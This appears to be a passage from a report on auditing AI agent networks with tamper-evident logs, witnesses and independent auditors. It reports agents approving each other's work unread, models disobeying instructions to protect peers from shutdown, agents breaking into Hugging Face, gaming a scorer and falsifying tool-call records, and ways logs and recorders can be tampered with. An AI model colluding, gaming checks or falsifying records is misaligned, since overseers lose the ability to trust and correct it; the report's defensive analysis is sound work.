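Peers that start out independent may not stay independent. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In each of ten rounds, two AI agents each complete a task and then judge the other's work. An agent may accept the work only after reading the other's complete log. But a typical log has at least 3,000 characters, and each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rules allow only rejection. After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right, and each right verdict earns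 10 points.

The work is correct about 87 per cent of the time. An agent that accepts everything unread therefore averages 8.7 points per verdict, while an agent that follows the rule averages 1.3. In the original tests of ten models, 93.6 per cent of games had at least one round in which both agents accepted without the log. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, although it requires no intent to deceive.

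A fine for approving bad work seems an obvious solution, but it has to be large. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting bad work costs a further $\lambda$. If $p$ is the chance that the work is correct, accepting everything unread still pays better than rejecting it whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The fine must exceed about 11 points at 87 per cent reliability and 196 points at 99 per cent, so the more reliable the agents are, the harder it is to keep them from approving each other's work unread.

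Luo and colleagues instead trained a model with rewards that depended on whether the agent had received the complete log. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the complete log fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent, with no detectable loss of task performance. The trained agent also kept to the rule when paired with an untrained partner that accepted everything. B's firm could train its own agents this way but would have trouble confirming that C's firm had done the same.

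Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, examined what happens after the habit has formed. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents that had begun to accept unread work, then continued the same histories under different conditions. The figures are the percentage of later rounds in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
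|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| A fine of 10 points and a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| A new agent replaces one of the pair, rewards continue | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| A new agent replaces one of the pair, rewards stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents lose their memory, rewards stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing one agent was only a partial fix. The newcomer never accepted unread work, but the remaining agent still did so in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of its verdicts. Erasing both memories worked for every pair, but a witness that loses its memory also loses what it has learned about A, so its old checkpoints should be kept in separate storage.

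The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. This is a good argument for short proofs, because a witness can always check a consistency proof of under 2 kilobytes, but a witness that must read a log too long for its input can only break the rule or reject everything.

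Both studies use the same game, whose rule is impossible to follow, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a well-designed audit would fail. The studies do show that agents can stop checking without an attacker or an instruction to cheat, and that they may not resume checking after the reward ends.

Models may also protect each other when nobody rewards them for it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model, without being asked to protect it. They did so more often for models that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99 per cent. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes the research, from two University of California campuses, as the first to document this tendency. The tests concerned shutting models down, so they don't show how often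 a witness would hide a failed log check. A network's operators should be most careful when a failed check would lead to the removal of the agent being checked.

Agents have also coordinated outside such games. Luo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Independent investigators found that the agents were trying to make the scoring program mark unsolvable tasks as passed.

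To detect coordination, an auditor needs records of both agents' messages and their actions. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing collusion, analyses the two together because each alone can lead to a different conclusion. If node C tells node A that it will check the log and then approves it without reading it, the messages alone would look fine.

### Checking costs more than agreeing

Even a witness with no wish to protect A may approve its log unread, since checking takes computing time and the log is usually fine. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. Suppose a check costs $c$, a share $q$ of logs is faulty, and a witness that approves a faulty log unread has a chance $d$ of being caught and fined $F$. Checking is worth the cost only if

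$$q\,d\,F > c$$

If one log in 1,000 is faulty and the network catches one in ten cases where a peer approves a faulty log without checking it, the fine must be more than 10,000 times the cost of a check to give peers a financial reason to check.

People who run blockchain nodes describe the same problem. Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Defining DLT Immutability*, asked seven of them whether they check the code of an upgrade before installing it. One never did because of a lack of time. Another left it to operators who understood the code better, and a third reviewed it about 90 per cent of the time. One said that many operators earn only 50 or 100 dollars a week from a chain, and another doubted that anyone would act on an objection. Seven interviews can't show how common this is, but they show how few people may check the code even when a network has many verifiers.

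Planting errors in logs gives witnesses more reason to check them. If one log in 100 contains a deliberate error, and the network catches every witness that misses one, a fine of about 100 times the cost of a check is enough to discourage witnesses from skipping checks. But the planted error must not be a contradictory checkpoint signed with A's real key, because that would be permanent proof that A was faulty. The network would need decoy logs that have their own keys and that witnesses can't tell from real ones. Decoys cost money to run, take up witnesses' time and test only for the kinds of error their designers thought of.

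Paying witnesses to agree makes the dilemma worse. Bittensor is a blockchain network in which validators score the AI services that other members provide. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) explains that a validator earns more when its scores are close to the consensus. The scores are public, so a validator can copy them. According to Bittensor's *Weight Copying*, copiers often earn more than honest validators at much lower cost. If most validators copy, the consensus depends on the few who still test the services.

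Other AI networks use similar rules. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025) describes payments that rise as a validator's scores approach the consensus, and *PolyLink* (2025) describes fines for validators whose scores are too far from the median. A witness could lose money under such rules for being the only one to notice that A had changed 9,000 to 900. If a witness can produce proof, such as two contradictory signatures, the network should pay for the proof and ignore the majority.

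Witnesses can't copy verdicts that they can't see. *TRUST* (2026), a design for auditing AI systems, therefore has auditors commit to their votes before revealing them. For A's log, this would work as follows:

1. Each witness chooses "pass" or "fail", adds a random number and publishes the hash of the two together.
2. After the deadline, each witness reveals its verdict and random number.
3. The network recomputes each hash. A witness that doesn't reveal its verdict loses its deposit for that round.

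Without the random number, anyone could hash the two possible verdicts and see which one matched. The extra round delays the result. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes a similar remedy that hides scores until they are out of date. Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposes an extra penalty for validators that copy or react to others' scores.

Hiding the verdicts until the deadline stops witnesses from copying the ones already submitted, but they can still guess. If node A's log has passed every check for a year, a lazy witness can commit to "pass" each time without checking and will nearly always agree with the others. Witnesses can also share their verdicts privately before the deadline.

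*VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking language-model computations, makes guessing much harder. A verifier must commit to the results of its own computation before it learns which randomly chosen parts it has to reveal. It gets paid only if those parts pass a check, and it can't tell test requests from ordinary work. A network could apply the same method to replays of A's harness by making each witness commit to the program's state after every entry. This would show that someone had run the replay, though one witness could still pass its results to another. It wouldn't help when a witness has to judge whether an entry is plausible, because that judgment has no single correct sequence of steps.

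### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, who then have a reason to report what the client wants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires certain factories to have their pollution audited. The trial covered 473 factories, and the researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

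- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring the pollution.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. The new system made such reports 80 per cent less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change didn't come only from better auditors joining the trial. The factories also reduced their pollution, probably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

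The researchers introduced the parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy itself helped. The repeated measurements also served much the same purpose as planted errors. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's proposal to change something at random and see whether the auditor reports it, but pollution varies enough for repeat visits to work instead.

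Under the new system, auditors received 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the old one. The old price was often too low to pay for all the required measurements, so some auditors probably skipped them.

This is the best available evidence that changing who hires auditors changes what they report, although it comes from people measuring pollution rather than software checking logs. It suggests that A's firm shouldn't choose or pay the witnesses for its own log. The firms behind A to E could instead pay into a common fund, draw the witnesses at random and have someone else repeat a fifth of the checks.

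Not every network can assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Reid and colleagues distinguish networks by how much governance the agents share. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can impose any audit system, but all the witnesses then have the same operator, so their signatures give an outsider little assurance. Firms that share a set of rules can agree on a common fund. In an open network, no central authority can make anyone pay or accept an assigned auditor.

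Random assignment also fails if all the members want to hide the same thing. Suppose a regulator limits payments by purchasing agents to 1,000, and all five firms break the limit. None of them gains by exposing A, so whichever firm is drawn as A's witness will sign. The regulator would have to require a witness that does no business with any of the five, and that witness would need to see payment records as well as checkpoints.

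## What do AI systems, draft standards and laws require today?

The EU's AI Act requires some firms to keep logs, but not to have a witness of this kind. Ordinary practice doesn't provide one either. Dai and colleagues looked at sixteen agent frameworks and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting its writer. Several designs published in 2026 try to make such a check possible.

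Two of them are Internet-Drafts, proposals that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless the author renews them. They are not binding, but a firm that claims to follow one has to meet the requirements marked "must". The word "should" marks a recommendation. One is Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, last revised in August 2026. The other, *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), proposes a package of files intended to prove what an agent did in one session.

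The gateway in *aiAuthZ*, Oswal and Cadeddu's ledger, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric all have working software. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes only a design, in which a firm publishes hashes of its agents' most important messages, approvals and actions on a blockchain.

| Design | Who writes the log | Who checks it, and against what | What the check supports |
|---|---|---|---|
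| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif), two lowest trust levels | The agent | Anyone with the log, against the log itself | Unaltered, except by people with the key, and only if the agent signs its records |
| Agent Audit Trail, higher trust levels | A separate recorder, as a recommendation | Anyone with the log, against the log and any outside timestamps | Unaltered, except by whoever controls the recorder |
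| AIVS (Stone) | The agent's software | Whoever receives the package, with a program inside it | Order and type of actions unaltered, but not their inputs or results |
| *aiAuthZ* | A gateway on a separate host | The gateway's operator, or an outsider with an earlier hash | Unaltered since the last hash that an outsider holds |
| Ledger of Oswal and Cadeddu | The vendor's control system | The customer, with an independent tool and earlier exports | Unaltered since the customer's last export |
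| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | Recording software around the agent | An outsider, against checkpoints that witnesses have cosigned | Unaltered and the same for everyone, for runs that reached the log |
| Architecture of Brömme | Authorised recording components | An auditor, against hashes on a blockchain | Unaltered since the hash reached the blockchain |

None of these checks shows that a log is true, and they can show that it is complete only for actions that must pass through the recorder.

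### Does a separate recorder have no reason to lie?

Sharif sorts agents into five trust levels by how well others can verify their identity. At the two lowest levels, no authority has vouched for the agent, and it may write its own log. From the third level up, a separate component, such as a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through, should write the log and sign it with its own key. This order is a little strange, because outsiders know least about the agents that may record themselves.

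Sharif argues that a separate recorder gives stronger evidence because it has "no incentive to omit or alter records", but the people who control the recorder do have incentives. In the draft's example, a payment agent at a fictional company, Acme, transfers 500 pounds, and the recorder is a gateway in Acme's own internet domain. None of the six records in the example is signed. If A's firm used this arrangement, its operator could have the gateway write 900 instead of 9,000. ISO/IEC's definition of independence would make the gateway's record a first-party record, even though the agent didn't write it.

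A separate recorder is still useful against a faulty or compromised agent, which can't edit a log it has no access to. Sharif's notes for implementers recommend a better safeguard against the agent's operator, a second, append-only copy of the log that someone else controls and that is compared with the first every hour or day. Sharif suggests giving control of the second copy to a compliance team or an outside auditor. A compliance team at A's firm would answer to the same managers as the agent's operator, so only the outside auditor would satisfy B's firm. Both copies come from the same recorder, so comparing them can reveal a later change but not a payment that the recorder left out.

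The August revision also requires the recorder in a high-risk system to write one entry before any action that moves money and another afterwards. A crash in the middle of a payment would then leave a trace. But the recorder itself labels an entry as written beforehand, and the verification steps check only that the label suits the type of entry. A dishonest recorder could therefore write both entries a week after the payment.

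To prove the order, A would have to send the hash of the earlier entry to someone else, such as a public timestamping service, before paying. Sharif recommends such a service for the two highest trust levels and estimates that it would delay each record by 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is short compared with most model calls.

### Deleting an entry without breaking the chain

European data protection law sometimes gives people the right to have their personal data erased. This is a problem for a hash chain, because removing an entry looks the same as tampering.

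Sharif's solution is a tombstone, a placeholder that keeps the erased entry's identifier, time and link to the previous entry. Suppose A's firm has to erase entry 4. Entry 5 still contains $h_4$, which doesn't match the hash of the tombstone. The tombstone therefore includes a copy of $h_4$, and the verifier accepts the mismatch because this copy agrees with the one in entry 5.

Anyone can copy $h_4$ from entry 5, so an outsider with a stolen database password could replace entry 4 with a tombstone containing the right hash and a legal-sounding reason. The draft requires no new signature for this. Instead, the tombstone keeps the old signature, which covers the erased content and so can't be valid for the tombstone. The outsider can't hide that an entry once existed, but the 9,000 is gone, and the verifier has accepted a deletion that an ordinary hash chain would have exposed.

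The draft's verification steps also make no exception for tombstones. A program that follows those steps exactly must report every lawful erasure as tampering, even though the tombstone rule requires accepting it. Two firms could therefore both follow the draft and disagree about the same log. Requiring a fresh signature on each tombstone, and changing the verification steps to match, would fix most of this.

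The gateway in *aiAuthZ* avoids the break because its chain covers a hash of each message or tool call instead of the encrypted content. The operator can erase the content and keep the hash, so the chain remains valid, and the erasure gets its own entry. The remaining hash poses a small privacy risk, because someone who knows all of a short message except an amount could try different amounts until one matched the hash.

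### A package that includes its own checker

Stone's package contains the log, an optional signature, the signer's public key and a short program that verifies the log. The recipient doesn't need to contact any server, blockchain or authority.

This is convenient, but B's firm would rely on a program supplied by A's operator, who could send one that approves everything. B's firm can avoid this by writing its own checker, since the procedure is public and takes only a few lines of code. The public key is harder to replace. It comes in the same package, and Stone acknowledges that only the sender vouches for it.

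The hash formula has a more serious flaw. For each action, it covers only seven fields:

$$h_i = H(\text{number},\ \text{session},\ \text{action type},\ \text{tool},\ \text{cost},\ \text{time},\ h_{i-1})$$

The hashes don't cover the action's inputs or outputs. If entry 4 is a call to a payment tool with 9,000 among its inputs, anyone who can edit the file can change that to 900 without affecting any hash, unless the harness also listed the payment as the action's cost. The signature doesn't help, because it covers only the hashes. The error message field is also unprotected, so someone could make a failed payment look successful.

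Stone's draft allows software to shorten long outputs and states that this is harmless because the hash doesn't cover them. This contradicts the draft's claim that a change to any field is detectable. Hashing the full output first and putting that hash in the chain would have allowed software to shorten outputs while keeping changes detectable. The draft expired in September 2026.

### Gateways and witnesses

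The gateway in *aiAuthZ* runs on a host that the agent has no credentials for. It approves or refuses each tool call and logs the decision before the call takes effect. Someone with full control of the gateway's database could still rewrite the whole log, and only a hash stored elsewhere would reveal the change. The gateway provides its latest hash for this purpose, but the operator has to store it elsewhere.

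By default, the gateway doesn't carry out the calls it approves, so an entry for 9,000 shows only that A had permission to pay. A can also bypass the gateway. In tests with two agent systems that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action without going through the gateway, so the gateway had no decision to log. A firm can prevent this by blocking every other route out of the agent's network, or by keeping all passwords and keys on the gateway, as in Ganesan's design.

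Oswal and Cadeddu describe the same gap for whole agents. An agent that never identifies itself to their control system leaves no entry in the ledger, and an agent outside the firm's controls is the least likely to identify itself. They have written software that searches code and network traffic for unidentified agents, but it isn't yet part of the running system.

NovaFabric is the only design in the table that uses witnesses to guard against a split view. Each customer has its own Merkle log, and independent witnesses cosign every checkpoint, following the approach of Syta and colleagues. Seyedkazemi Ardebili assumes that these witnesses follow the protocol, so a customer would still need to know who runs them.

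NovaFabric is designed never to hold up the agent, so it drops or summarises events if its local storage is full. In tests on ten scenarios, it recorded every expected model call and MCP tool call. It scored only about 65 per cent on a broader measure of the evidence each scenario should have produced, because it doesn't yet capture some types of event. Letting the agent continue despite a logging fault makes sense for most tasks, but for a payment of 9,000, A's firm would do better to make the agent wait until the log entry is safe.

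### When the agents belong to different organisations

Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, consider what happens when several organisations have agents in one shared environment. Each organisation can log its own agents, but after an incident nobody may be able to join the separate records into one account. They recommend three controls:

- a shared identity system that links every agent to an organisation others can verify
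- a shared, tamper-evident log, so that participants can check that no counterparty has altered it
- a signed record from each participant of what its own agents did

With these controls, A's firm would sign a record of sending 900 and B's firm a record of receiving 9,000. Every participant could see the conflict, and neither firm could later change its version. The other participants would still need the bank's records to find out which was true.

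Logs can also conflict even when everyone is honest. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may use the same word differently, and recommend that participants agree on the meaning of such terms in advance. For example, A might log a payment when it sends the order and B only when the money arrives, so their logs could differ on whether A had paid by the end of March.

They also suggest that both agents confirm a deal's terms in a structured message before committing to it. These messages are meant for people to review, but if both firms signed them, the messages would also be evidence of the agreed amount, like the countersigned delegations in Liu and Yu's design.

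Reid and colleagues exclude cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. Their controls are therefore designed mainly for agents that misbehave while their organisations cooperate. But B's firm suspects A's operator, so it would need at least a witness or a bank record that A's operator can't influence.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. Buying supplies for a company is probably not on the list, so A's firm may have no duty under the Act to log the 9,000.

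Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show, among other things, when each use started and ended and who verified the matches.

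Article 19 requires the provider, meaning the firm that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 gives firms that use the system a similar duty.

Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires a hash chain, a signature, an outside checkpoint or an independent recorder. As Stone points out, Article 19 doesn't specify a format either. A provider could keep its logs in an ordinary database where an administrator can edit any entry. Falsifying them might well break other rules, but neither article would help an authority detect it. An authority can demand access to the logs, but it gets them from the provider.

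The gap matters most after an accident. According to Brömme, Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The authority's main evidence may then be a log kept by the firm it is investigating. A provider may also delete its logs after six months, possibly before a dispute begins.

The duties don't apply yet. For the listed uses, a 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is August 2028. Some documents, including Sharif's draft of 19 August 2026, still give the old date.

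### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

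The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could ask for data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. But METR states that the report notes every redaction important to its conclusions.

METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The audit trial in Gujarat was designed to remove this kind of pressure.

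OpenAI attested that the transcripts of the agents' work were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI was vouching for its own log, and testing its claim would have required a copy or checkpoint from outside the company. Even if the attestation was honest, it didn't show that the entries were true when written. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool-call records that agents had falsified, though all the cases that METR found were small tests.

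Brömme cites the incident as a reason to keep evidence outside the environment that agents can influence, but acknowledges that a compromised recorder can publish the hash of a false record.

### How much of the record did the investigators have?

METR estimated how complete the transcripts were by comparing them with the agents' main message board. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one.

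The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The sample for this set contained 15 messages about the attack. METR could trace only three of them to the transcripts, and OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 such messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the activity, which nobody could have worked out from the 285 transcripts alone.

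OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. With about 1,300 transcripts in total, METR drew a new sample of 100 messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable author of another six, and it couldn't trace the last one. If 5 per cent of all messages had come from agents outside the set, a sample this good would turn up only about 4 per cent of the time:

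$$0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.037$$

METR's estimate that its agents were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity is therefore reasonable. METR estimates that the transcripts captured only a little over 90 per cent of the activity, because many of them have gaps or end early.

This is a good method, and an auditor could use it on any log that can be compared with a second record. Its main limit is that it can't find agents that never wrote on the board, and some agents communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software. This matched METR's understanding, but METR didn't check the figure carefully.

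By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, so they may have been able to change it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board in any important way but couldn't rule it out. If OpenAI had given an outsider a hash of the board's contents on 13 July, the end of the period under investigation, the investigators could have checked whether those contents had changed since then.

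There is even less evidence from before 6 July. OpenAI replaced the system that day and says the change erased the messages on an earlier board. METR saw only one transcript from before the change and had to rely on OpenAI's statement that no critical step was missing.

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not set out to confirm its claims. OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings, and METR had worked from OpenAI's logs, so agreement between the two reports would be weak confirmation. Hugging Face's account is a better check because the company saw the attack from its own side. It reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time.

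### An investigator that had taken part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the short pieces of text that language models process. The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the same model.

The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators spot-checked where they could. METR reports that one analysis missed a large amount of data and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific case in which the model had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

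The same model traced the 100 messages, but the risk there is smaller because a person can quickly compare each message with the action the model identifies as having sent it. It is much harder to check whether a summary of a very long transcript has left something out. For those summaries, a second check by another company's model would have been useful, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with it.
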